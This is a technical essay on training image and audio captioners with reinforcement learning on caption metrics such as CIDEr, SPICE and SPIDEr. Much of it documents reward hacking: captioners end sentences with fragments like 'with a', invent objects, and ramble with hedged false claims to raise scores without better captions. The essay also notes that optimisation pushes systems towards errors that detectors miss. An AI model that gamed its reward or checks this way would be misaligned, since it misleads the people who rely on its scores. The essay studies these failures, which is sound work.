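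$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(w)\big]=b\sum_w\nabla p_\theta(w)=b\,\nabla\sum_w p_\theta(w)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Suppose a captioner can write only two captions for the plane photograph, "A plane flying over a mountain" and "A kite flying over a beach", each with probability 0.5. They scored 0.72 and 0.28 in the earlier toy CIDEr calculation. A single parameter $\theta$ controls the probability p of the plane caption, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $\nabla\log p_\theta$ is 0.5 for the plane caption and −0.5 for the kite caption. Without a baseline, the estimated gradient is 0.36 if the captioner writes the plane caption and −0.14 if it writes the kite caption. The average is the correct gradient, 0.11, but half the time the update makes the better caption less likely. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate is 0.11 for either caption.

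### From MIXER to self-critical training

Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, could not get plain REINFORCE to work, because a captioner with random parameters writes gibberish and nearly all gibberish scores about the same. Their method, MIXER, starts from a captioner already trained on likelihood. At first it applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each caption and likelihood training to the rest. It then extends the REINFORCE part backwards in stages until it covers the whole sentence. A small regression model predicts the reward, and that prediction is used as the baseline.

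With BLEU as the reward, MIXER raised BLEU-4 on COCO from 27.8 to 29.16. (Papers usually multiply scores by 100, so the 0.943 that topped the 2015 leaderboard becomes 94.3.) Ranzato and colleagues also tried MIXER on news summarisation and found an early sign that training on one metric can worsen another. Training on ROUGE raised ROUGE but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80.

A year later, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM (2016) introduced the method that became widely used. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* replaced the learned baseline with the score of the captioner's greedy caption, which it writes by taking the most probable word at every step, as it would in use. A randomly sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy one. The baseline requires just one extra caption per image.

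Each word's probability comes from a raw score, which the captioner converts into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total). If $w^s$ is the sampled caption and $\hat w$ the greedy one, the update changes the raw score of word v at position t in proportion to

$$\big(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\big)\big(\mathbf{1}[v=w^s_t]-p_\theta(v)\big)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the word the captioner sampled and 0 for all others. Suppose the greedy caption is the one about the kite and the sampled caption is the one about the plane. The difference in reward is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. Suppose also that after "A" the captioner considers only three words. With an exaggerated step size of 1, the update looks like this.

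| Second word | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| plane | 0.300 | +0.308 | 0.411 |
| kite | 0.500 | −0.220 | 0.404 |
| bird | 0.200 | −0.088 | 0.185 |

"Plane" is now the most probable second word, so the next greedy caption will begin "A plane" and the baseline will probably rise. A sampled kite caption would then score below the baseline and lose probability.

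The same 0.44 multiplies the update for every word of the sampled caption, so "flying" and "over" get credit for an improvement that came from "plane" and "mountain". Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, call the assumption behind this invalid. They cut the sampled caption at two points a few words apart, let the captioner finish the sentence from each, and credit the words in between with the difference in score. They report better results than with one reward for the whole caption. Rennie and colleagues had tried a word-by-word baseline and found no significant gain, so the cruder single reward seems to provide most of the benefit.

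Training on the metric at all mattered more than the choice of baseline. In one comparison on COCO, captioners trained on CIDEr averaged 110.4 over four runs with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. Plain REINFORCE worked because these captioners, like MIXER's, had already been trained on likelihood, but they did not need MIXER's gradual schedule.

### What training on each metric did to the others

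The best CIDEr score on COCO's official server in April 2017 was 104.9. An ensemble of four captioners that Rennie and colleagues had trained on CIDEr scored 114.7. Combining four captioners explains only a small part of this result. On the team's own test images, training on CIDEr raised the score of a single attention captioner (one that focuses on different image regions as it writes different words) from 99.0 to 111.3. An ensemble of four such captioners scored 114.7.

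They also took a simpler captioner without attention and trained copies of it on different metrics.

| Trained on | METEOR | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 24.1 | 90.9 | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| CIDEr | 25.5 | 106.3 | 54.3 | 31.9 |
| BLEU | 24.6 | 94.4 | 53.9 | 33.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 24.5 | 97.7 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| METEOR | 25.9 | 80.5 | 51.3 | 25.3 |

As expected, each copy did best on the metric it was trained on. The METEOR-trained copy, in the last row, gained 1.8 points on METEOR but got worse on every other metric and lost more than ten points on CIDEr. This is likely because METEOR gives more weight to recall than to precision, so a captioner can raise its score by adding words that might be in a reference. METEOR was not a better reward than CIDEr, even though in 2015 it had agreed with people better than CIDEr did on most of the challenge's questions.

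The CIDEr-trained copy improved on all four metrics and came within 0.4 points of the METEOR-trained copy on METEOR. Training on several metrics at once did no better overall. These results made CIDEr the standard reward. But all four metrics count words shared with the reference captions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the captions got better.

When Rennie and colleagues read the captions themselves, they found that the CIDEr-trained attention captioners did better on photographs of objects in odd places. For a boat beside a building, the likelihood-trained ensemble wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", and the CIDEr-trained ensemble wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". On ordinary COCO images, they found all their systems "qualitatively similar", although CIDEr had risen by more than ten points.

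### Captions that ended in "with a"

Vedantam and colleagues had expected captioners to game CIDEr, and they designed CIDEr-D, the variant that the COCO server runs, to resist it. It differs from plain CIDEr in three ways. It does not reduce words to their stems, so "plane fly" no longer earns the same credit as "planes flying". It penalises candidates whose length l(c) differs from the reference's length. And it clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does, but separately for each reference. For n-grams of one length,

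$$\mathrm{CIDEr\text{-}D}_n(c)=\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\;\frac{\min\big(g^n(c),g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

with σ = 6. The last two changes work together. Plain CIDEr measures only the angle between two vectors, so a long caption that repeats its safest words can raise its score. The length penalty makes such captions costly: being two words off takes about 5 percent of the score, six words 39 percent and twelve words 86 percent. Without clipping, a captioner could still repeat safe words until it reached the right length.

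These defences didn't prevent reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the captions don't improve, in the first captioners trained on CIDEr-D. A captioner ends each caption with a special end token, which is not a word and which metrics normally ignore. When Rennie and colleagues left this token out of the reward, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" at the ends of captions accounted for most of the gains in score.

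The plane photograph shows why an incomplete ending can raise the score. One of its five references is "A mountain view with a plume of smoke in the background", so the candidate "A plane flying over a mountain with a" gets a match for "with a" that the complete sentence does not. The credit is small because "with a" is common, but the two extra words barely affect the length penalty, and clipping does not reduce the credit because the fragment occurs only once. Almost any image has a reference that contains "with a", "in the" or "on top of".

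The fix was to count the end token as a word in both the candidate and the references. The first reference for the plane photograph ends "flying over a mountain", so a candidate that stops at "mountain" now also matches the n-gram made of "a", "mountain" and the end token. A candidate that runs on to "with a" loses that match and adds n-grams, such as "a" followed by the end token, that almost no reference contains, because people finish their sentences. Unmatched n-grams lengthen the candidate's vector and lower its score. Rennie and colleagues say that the change "completely resolved this issue".

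The problem with omitting the End of Sequence token had been described in an appendix, but Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) found in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* that much of the field had missed it. They inspected the code of 25 captioners published from 2018 to 2022. Twelve counted the token, eight left it out, and for five they could find no code. Readers would not notice the omission from a paper's sample captions, because only about half the captions end badly.

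Hu and colleagues measured the effect by training the same captioner both ways from four starting points. These are the averages on COCO's test images.

| Reward | CIDEr-D | Captions ending in a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Token counted | 128.9 | – |
| Token left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Token left out, fragments removed before scoring | 127.3 | 0% |

The fragments account for the whole gain, since without them the captions score lower than those of the properly trained captioner. A two-point gain matters because rival captioners often differed by no more than that. Hu and colleagues retrained AoANet, a leading captioner of 2019, without the token, and its score rose from 127.6 to 131.0, close to the 131.8 that a leading captioner of 2020 reached with the token. Anyone who compared the two papers' scores without reading the code could have mistaken the effect of fragments like "with a" for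 a year of progress.

*CIDEr-R* (2021) points out that CIDEr-D applies the same length penalty whether the reference has ten words or sixty. CIDEr-R's penalty is looser for longer references, and it adds a separate penalty for repetition. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) penalises the end token during training to get more detailed captions. According to its analysis, the penalty acts on whole sentences that would stop early, so the captioner does not just add the details at the end.

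### Invented objects

A caption can be grammatical, complete and high-scoring while mentioning things that are not in the picture. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), one captioner described a photograph of a woman on the phone as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and another as "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The photograph showed no bench, yet the first caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr and the second 0.54.

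To count such errors they designed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It covers the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined in the images. A list of synonyms maps words to objects, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or any reference caption mentions it, and every other object in the candidate counts as hallucinated. CHAIR has two forms:

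$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. Lower values in the table are better. The first two captioners listed do not use attention.

| Captioner | CIDEr, likelihood | CIDEr, self-critical | CHAIRs, likelihood | CHAIRs, self-critical |
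|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five captioners. Hallucination rose for the three with attention, which were also the best captioners. TopDown had the largest increase on both measures, and the number of its captions with an invented object rose from about 420 to 680 on a test set of 5,000 images. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise invented objects enough. Consistent with this, the most common invented object was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top", and a guess of that kind will often match a reference caption.

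The case is weaker for Att2In than the table makes it look. All these captions come from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step instead of one. Beam search reduced hallucination in the likelihood-trained captioners, but it could increase it after self-critical training. Written greedily, the self-critical Att2In's captions had a CHAIRs of 10.8 percent, no worse than the likelihood-trained version at its best. So the side effect depends on the captioner and on how it writes, though the general pattern held up. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also reports that self-critical training raises the metrics and makes captioners hallucinate more. (Later researchers have used CHAIR itself as a reward.)

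### Fewer words and more generic captions

CIDEr training also shrinks a captioner's vocabulary. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2023) show four photographs of boats, one taken at night and another in black and white. A captioner trained on CIDEr described all four as "a group of boats sitting in the water".

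In their explanation, likelihood training already leads captioners to overuse common words. A policy gradient can reward only the captions that the captioner samples, and these contain mostly common words. Common words therefore gain probability at the expense of rare ones, and the captioner samples rare words even less often. A word like "docked" can't earn a reward if the captioner never samples it, even when it is the right word. Rennie and colleagues' figures show the same sharpening. Their likelihood-trained and CIDEr-trained attention ensembles both described one photograph as "a white bird flying over a body of water", but the typical probability of each word was 0.63 for the first ensemble and 0.98 for the second.

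Honda and colleagues measured the effect on three captioners, again on 5,000 COCO images. They tested how distinctive each caption was by entering it into a search program and checking whether the image it was written for came first. The last column shows RefCLIPScore, a later metric that uses a model trained on web images and their texts to compare the candidate caption with both the image and the reference captions.

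| Captioner | Training | Distinct words used | CIDEr | Right image first | RefCLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | likelihood | 689 | 110.7 | 19.0% | 79.9 |
| Att2in | CIDEr | 445 | 117.4 | 16.3% | 79.7 |
| UpDown | likelihood | 878 | 109.2 | 21.8% | 80.0 |
| UpDown | CIDEr | 577 | 122.7 | 21.1% | 80.5 |
| Transformer | likelihood | 935 | 112.2 | 26.5% | 80.9 |
| Transformer | CIDEr | 753 | 127.7 | 26.6% | 81.3 |

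All three models lost vocabulary, and two of them lost about a third of it. Captions became clearly less distinctive for Att2in and slightly less distinctive for UpDown, but not for the Transformer. These results suggest that CIDEr training fails to make captions more distinctive despite a large rise in score, though it doesn't always make them less distinctive.

### Did people like the captions better?

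A higher CIDEr score would justify some hallucinated objects if people preferred the captions overall, but there is little evidence that they do. Rennie and colleagues reported metrics and examples, without human ratings. Rohrbach and colleagues had people rate captions for 500 images, including captions from both versions of TopDown, but they reported only how well metrics correlated with the ratings, not which version people preferred. (Adding a term for the absence of hallucination raised CIDEr's correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.) Liu and colleagues did ask people to compare captioners trained on different rewards, in a study of SPICE as a reward.

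RefCLIPScore gives indirect evidence, since nobody trained these captioners on it and it agrees with people better than CIDEr does. CIDEr training raised it by 0.5 points for UpDown and 0.4 for the Transformer, and lowered it by 0.2 for Att2in. Human captions scored 82.0, so the Transformer closed about a third of its gap to them, which looks like a real but modest improvement. The CIDEr scores for the same captions are much less believable, at 88.4 for the human captions and 127.7 for the CIDEr-trained Transformer.

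Two studies asked people about captioners already trained on CIDEr. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) argue that training on a metric makes captions less readable. They used n-grams from natural language to restrict which words the captioner could choose, and people found the resulting captions more readable than those from unrestricted training.

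The other study is more informative about CIDEr. Honda and colleagues took the CIDEr-trained Transformer and retrained only its last layer, for a single pass over the reference captions, with extra weight on words that the captioner thought improbable. Its vocabulary grew from 753 distinct words to 1,776, and its CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 103.1, a very large drop by leaderboard standards. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated the new captions 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.42 before, and 4.84 for fluency, against 4.83. They also found the new captions significantly more distinctive. The test covered only 50 images, so it could have missed a small loss of quality, but a drop of nearly 25 points should have shown up in the ratings if CIDEr still measured quality at that level.

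### Comparing captions within a group

In 2023, both Hu and colleagues and Honda and colleagues still described the two-stage recipe of likelihood training followed by self-critical training on CIDEr as standard. Most later changes to the algorithm concern the baseline. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) replaced the greedy caption's score with the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image, which improved results without extra computation.

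Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) builds on a similar comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed it for training large language models, and Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, applied it to captions. The captioner writes a group of captions for an image, five in Liang's experiments. Caption i, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

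and training raises the probability of captions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Two further terms hold the captioner back. One limits how far a single update can change a caption's probability, and the other penalises the captioner for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Self-critical training has neither, and Liang found that it occasionally collapsed, with scores on the validation images suddenly dropping.

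On COCO, Liang's likelihood-trained captioner scored 84.3 on CIDEr. Self-critical training raised this to 97.6 and GRPO to 100.0. SPICE, which was not part of the reward, stayed at 16.4 under self-critical training and rose to 17.1 under GRPO. On the much smaller Flickr8K collection, self-critical training lowered METEOR and SPICE, while GRPO raised both slightly. These results are encouraging, but the captioner was small and scored below the simplest of Rennie and colleagues' captioners from 2016. Liang reports no human ratings.

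Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can treat small differences in a caption metric like large ones. Five captions with CIDEr scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 get advantages of 1.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.5. Five captions with scores of 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87 get the same advantages. Differences that small often depend on whether a reference writer put "on" or "on top of", and GRPO pushes the captioner towards the higher-scoring phrase as hard as it would push it from "kite" to "plane".

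## Rewarding SPICE, and the SPIDEr compromise

CIDEr became the standard reward even though it had placed the human captions seventh in the 2015 challenge. SPICE had placed them first and agreed far better with the judges' overall verdict, so it was the obvious metric to try next. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, tried it on a version of Google's Show and Tell captioner. They started from a likelihood-trained copy and used a policy gradient to raise its SPICE score. (To judge each word separately, they let the captioner finish the sentence several times from that word and averaged the rewards.)

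The captions were detailed, long and repetitive. For a photograph of a fire engine in a city street, the captioner began with "a red double decker bus on a city street" and ended with "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on". For a group of people playing a video game, it mentioned "a man in a chair holding a nintendo wii remote" and then began describing the man in the chair again. Liu and colleagues print four of these captions. Each is thirty words long, which is where they cut captions off, and three break off in the middle of a phrase, so the captioner had apparently stopped ending its sentences.

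### Why rambling pays

SPICE is $2m/(n_c+n_S)$, so a false claim lowers the score by adding to the candidate's tuple count $n_c$ but not to the matches $m$. Repeating a claim doesn't change the score, because the tuples form a set.

Another of the four photographs shows a man leafing through a book. All five references mention the man and the book, and some add a bed, a table or a black jacket. Parsing the references by hand and merging the results gives 19 tuples. The table shows the SPICE-trained captioner's caption at successive lengths.

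| Part of the caption | Tuples so far | Matches | Precision | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a man sitting in front of a book" | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| "and a laptop on a table" | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| "with a laptop computer on top of a table" | 11 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| most of the previous phrase again | 11 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

No reference mentions a laptop, so the second phrase adds two false tuples, one for the laptop and one for its place on the table. The score still rises because the phrase also adds the table, which one writer in five mentioned. The third phrase lowers the score because it adds four new tuples, all false, but repeating most of the earlier content does not lower it further.

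The first row happens to be the whole caption that another copy of the captioner wrote for this photograph, after training on a mix of the older metrics. SPICE rates the thirty-word version about the same as this plain sentence. (The difference of 0.01 is too small to trust, since another parser might reverse it.)

The SPICE-trained captioner seems to have included the laptop as a hedge. The likelihood-trained captioner had described the photograph as a man in front of a laptop computer, so the image was probably hard to read, and the SPICE-trained copy named both a laptop and a book. At a score of 0.27, an extra claim raises the score on average if it has more than about a 13 percent chance of matching. A short caption with the right details would score higher, since "a man sitting at a table with a book" gets 0.32, but the captioner has to identify the object correctly to write it. Nothing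 in the reward makes the captioner stop once it has used up its reasonable guesses. Liu and colleagues attribute the bad captions to SPICE's indifference to syntax. That explains the grammar, but the captions are probably long more because even unlikely guesses can raise the expected score.

### What a correlation leaves untested

Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. They argue that SPICE gives good captions high scores but also gives high scores to captions that nobody would call good.

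A correlation study checks both criteria only for the captions it includes. In the 2015 challenge, these came from fifteen captioners and from people. Neither source produces sentences like the one about the bus on the street with a bus, because people don't write that way and the captioners had learned to imitate people. The study therefore contained no evidence about how SPICE scores such sentences. Training on SPICE, however, searches among all the sentences the captioner can produce and moves towards those that score highest. The human judgements cover only a small part of that range, and nothing in the training confines the search to that part.

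An invented metric shows how large the gap can be. For the photograph of the plane and the mountain, it counts how many of eight words appear in the candidate caption, counting each word only once: plane, flying, smoke, blue, sky, snowy, mountain and distance.

| Candidate | A person's rating, 1 to 5 | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A kite on a beach | 1 | 0 |
| A mountain | 2 | 1 |
| A plane in the sky | 3 | 2 |
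| A plane flying over a mountain | 4 | 3 |
| A plane trailing smoke flying over a snowy mountain | 5 | 5 |
| Plane mountain sky smoke blue flying snowy distance | 1 | 8 |

The metric orders each of the ten pairs of the first five captions correctly, so Kendall's tau is 1. But the caption it scores highest is the list of words in the last row. A researcher who collected another thousand ordinary captions might never discover this, because ordinary captions are not word lists. Training a captioner on the metric and showing people its captions would quickly expose the problem.

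A metric that correlates better with human judgments can be a worse reward. SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with the judges' overall verdict, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr, but a captioner trained on SPICE produced rambling captions. Captioners trained on CIDEr mostly kept writing short, readable sentences, at least once the reward calculation included the end token. A reward needs to give low scores to the bad captions that training can produce, and CIDEr does this better because long or oddly worded captions lose most of their score.

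The general principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. For SPICE, the regularity was that captions stating many of the references' facts tend to be good. It held for captioners not trained to state as many of those facts as possible. But Goodhart's law doesn't specify how badly a given measure will fail. CIDEr training produced stray endings and invented objects, a much milder failure than that of SPICE training.

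### An equal mix on unequal scales

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to combine SPICE with CIDEr in a metric they called SPIDEr:

$$\mathrm{SPIDEr}(c)=\frac{\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)+\mathrm{SPICE}(c)}{2}$$

"Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr" settled on equal weights for SPICE and CIDEr after some initial experiments. SPICE was meant to keep the captions faithful to the image and CIDEr to keep them fluent. The paper also argues that SPIDEr must give good captions high scores because both of its parts do. This is doubtful for CIDEr, since the paper's introduction notes that human captions score below the challenge winners on the standard metrics, including CIDEr.

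CIDEr-D has more influence than SPICE when the two are weighted equally, because its factor of ten lets it reach 10, while SPICE cannot exceed 1. In *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning*, Zha, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a captioner on CIDEr. It scored 1.264 on CIDEr and 0.216 on SPICE, so CIDEr makes up 85 percent of the sum of the two.

The share of the total is only a rough guide, however, because policy gradient training subtracts a baseline. A metric's influence depends on how much its score varies between the captions that the captioner might write for one image. For rambling captions, CIDEr has nearly all the influence. The references for the man with the book have between ten and twelve words, so a thirty-word caption is at least eighteen words too long, and CIDEr-D's length penalty removes about 99 percent of its score. If Liu and colleagues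 used CIDEr-D as the reward, as they did in reporting their results, a rambling caption would lose nearly all its CIDEr score and gain at most a few hundredths on SPICE. So the length penalty, more than any sensitivity to fluency, probably stopped the rambling.

SPICE has more influence among captions of ordinary length. Zha and colleagues trained the same captioner on several rewards and multiplied the scores by 100.

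| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 38.3 | 28.2 | 126.4 | 21.6 |
| SPIDEr | 37.8 | 27.8 | 125.3 | 23.1 |
| METEOR | 33.6 | 29.6 | 113.0 | 22.8 |

Switching the reward from CIDEr to SPIDEr raised SPICE by 1.5 points, about 7 percent, and lowered CIDEr by 1.1 points, less than 1 percent. But the average of the two, which is SPIDEr itself, rose only from 74.0 to 74.2, so a captioner trained on CIDEr alone scored nearly as high on SPIDEr as one trained on SPIDEr. Computing SPICE is also very slow, so Zha and colleagues used CIDEr for most of their experiments.

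The METEOR row is a reason not to read too much into the extra SPICE points. Training on METEOR raised SPICE almost as much as training on SPIDEr did, but it lowered CIDEr by more than thirteen points.

### What people thought of the captions

Liu and colleagues then had people rate the results, which few others had done. They captioned 492 images from the COCO test set with three versions of the captioner. One had only likelihood training, and the other two had further training, one on SPIDEr and one on a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Three experienced raters saw each caption next to its image and judged it bad, okay, good or excellent. The researchers used the majority rating and dropped images on which all three raters disagreed. A caption was bad if it missed the main content of the image or included obviously invented things. The researchers counted all other captions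 as "not bad", because their main aim was to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

For likelihood training, 38 percent of captions were rated "not bad", and SPIDEr led the standard mix by 4 points. *ACES* (2024), a paper about evaluating audio captions, reports a 10.56 percent gain for SPIDEr over likelihood training. If these gains are in percentage points, as in Liu and colleagues' own chart, the shares are about 49 percent for SPIDEr and 45 percent for the standard mix. The automatic scores come from COCO's server.

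| Captions | CIDEr-D | METEOR | BLEU-4 | "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.294 | 38% |
| Trained on the standard mix | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.332 | about 45% |
| Trained on SPIDEr | 1.000 | 0.251 | 0.322 | about 49% |
| Human captions (505 other images) | – | – | – | 87% |

The SPIDEr-trained captioner scored lower than the mix-trained one on all seven metrics the server reported, yet people preferred its captions. The difference is about twenty images (sign test, p = 0.014). Both metric-trained captioners also beat the one trained on likelihood (p = 0.003 for the mix, p < 0.001 for SPIDEr). This is the best evidence so far that training on a metric can produce captions people like better, but it comes from a weak captioner with plenty of room for improvement. Honda and colleagues found no loss in people's ratings when a much stronger captioner's CIDEr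 score fell by nearly 25 points.

It is less clear that SPICE accounts for the 4 points. Judging by the scores of the captioner trained on the standard mix, CIDEr contributes only about a fifth of that reward and METEOR about a quarter. CIDEr contributes most of SPIDEr, so the two rewards differ in their share of CIDEr as well as in whether they include SPICE. The standard mix also includes METEOR, and training on METEOR had harmed captioners' other scores in Rennie and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a captioner on CIDEr alone, which scored 0.995 on CIDEr-D, but they left it out of the human study, so it is unknown whether adding SPICE helped.

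The SPIDEr paper also reports no human ratings for the SPICE-trained captioner. Its introduction says that people judged the captions poor, but the paper supports this only with the four printed examples and then "ignore[s] pure SPICE". The examples are bad enough that a survey would probably have confirmed that judgment, but it would also have shown how many of the captions were that bad.

### SPIDEr in audio captioning

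SPIDEr was used for longer in audio captioning, where a system takes a recording and writes a sentence such as "a fishing reel is being wound up and a bell is ringing". The main contest for these systems was part of the DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events). It uses the Clotho dataset, whose recordings last 15 to 30 seconds and have five human captions each. DCASE ranked entries by SPIDEr in 2021 and, according to *Improving Audio Captioning Models with Fine-grained Audio Features, Text Embedding Supervision* (2023), kept it as the official metric until 2022.

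*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a weakness of that choice with one recording. The reference caption is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background". The last column averages the CIDEr and SPICE scores.

| Candidate | CIDEr | SPICE | SPIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman speaking with crinkling noise | 0.11 | 0 | 0.06 |
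| Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| The same, with "and in the" at the end | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The first candidate is correct but scores almost nothing. The second mentions wind that isn't in the image, and the third adds three meaningless words to the second. CIDEr rewards those words, as it rewarded the unfinished endings of Rennie and colleagues' captions, and SPICE ignores them because they contain no tuple. So neither half of SPIDEr penalizes an unfinished sentence, and counting the end token in the reward doesn't help in a contest that scores the finished text without that token.

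Zhou and colleagues also collected human judgements on 3,421 pairs of audio captions. The machine captions came from several systems, including one trained by reinforcement learning that had placed second in a DCASE challenge. The table gives the share of pairs of machine captions on which each metric matched the human judgement, for the Clotho and AudioCaps datasets.

| Metric | AudioCaps | Clotho |
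|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| CIDEr | 61.2% | 56.0% |
| Sentence-BERT | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| FENSE | 84.6% | 72.8% |

SPICE did no better than chance. It had been the best of the metrics at this kind of comparison on the photographs in PASCAL-50S, with 68.2 percent, although that test counted ties as correct. Part of the drop must come from the subject matter, because audio captions seldom mention the attributes and spatial relations that SPICE scores. The captions from reinforcement-trained models may also contribute, but the published figures don't separate them from the rest.

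Sentence-BERT is a sentence-embedding model, like the one SoftSPICE uses for its tuples. Zhou and colleagues apply it to whole sentences and average the cosine similarity between the candidate and each reference. Their metric, FENSE (Fluency ENhanced Sentence-bert Evaluation), adds a penalty for broken sentences. To detect these, the researchers damaged correct captions by rule, for instance by deleting a verb, repeating an event or appending "and a", and trained a second language model to recognise the damage. If this detector puts the probability of an error above 0.9, FENSE divides the caption's score by ten. On 723 machine captions that the researchers had checked themselves, 96.8 percent of the captions the detector flagged were faulty, and it caught 76.4 percent of all the faulty ones.

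In 2023 the organisers attached the same penalty to SPIDEr. Under the rules in DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023), the ranking used SPIDEr-FL, which is

$$\mathrm{SPIDEr\text{-}FL}(c)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{SPIDEr}(c)/10 & \text{if the detector finds an error}\\ \mathrm{SPIDEr}(c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty changed the rankings in the results that DCASE (2023) published. Two entries from Hanyang University in Seoul, both trained by reinforcement learning on CIDEr, came second and third of 29 by SPIDEr, with scores of 0.335 and 0.330. By SPIDEr-FL they scored 0.231 and 0.229 and came 26th and 27th, below the organisers' baseline. The winner scored 0.327 on both metrics, so the detector had found almost no errors in its captions.

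In *Improving Automated Audio Captioning Fluency Through Data Augmentation and Ensemble Selection*, Kim, Park and colleagues at Hanyang (2023) report that self-critical training on CIDEr raised one captioner's SPIDEr from 0.291 to 0.320 but lowered its SPIDEr-FL from 0.290 to 0.154. If the faulty captions had average scores before the penalty, the detector flagged nearly 60 percent of all captions after this training, compared with fewer than 1 percent before. Of the team's individual captioners, the one with the highest SPIDEr score produced the caption "a fishing line is being wound up and a keys in".

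Their solution was to combine captioners. An ensemble of four likelihood-trained captioners and one trained on CIDEr scored 0.341 on SPIDEr and 0.332 on SPIDEr-FL, higher than any single captioner on both. For the same recording, the team's ensembles produced the sentence about the fishing reel and the bell. The ensembles kept most of the gain in score and avoided the broken sentences, but the reward stayed the same. *CoNeTTE* (Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier, 2023) avoided the method and left reinforcement-trained systems out of its comparisons because such systems tend to write poor, repetitive captions.

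This kind of fluency penalty can detect known faults, but the argument about correlation also applies to it. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the detector missed almost a quarter of the faulty captions, and those came from systems that had not been trained to evade it. Training a captioner on SPIDEr-FL would push it towards the errors that the detector misses.

The contest changed its ranking metric again in 2024. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2024) ranks entries by FENSE and lists SPIDEr and SPIDEr-FL only for comparison. *ACES* still called those two the standard in March of that year. The switch removed both CIDEr and SPICE from the ranking but kept the penalty for broken sentences. The organisers also began to report how many different words each captioner uses, but this does not affect the ranking.

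## Critics trained to tell human captions from machine captions

The fluency detector in FENSE learned from captions that its designers had damaged on purpose. Cui and colleagues had used the same trick in 2018, but to produce the whole score. Their metric is a critic, a classifier that learns to tell human captions from machine captions. A candidate's score is the critic's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it:

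$$\mathrm{score}(c)=P(\text{a person wrote }c\mid\text{image})$$

This is a version of the Turing test, and it closely matches question M2 of the 2015 challenge, which was whether a caption passed for human writing. Training the critic requires no human ratings, because each caption's label is its source. COCO supplies the human captions, and any captioner can supply the machine captions.

### How the critic works

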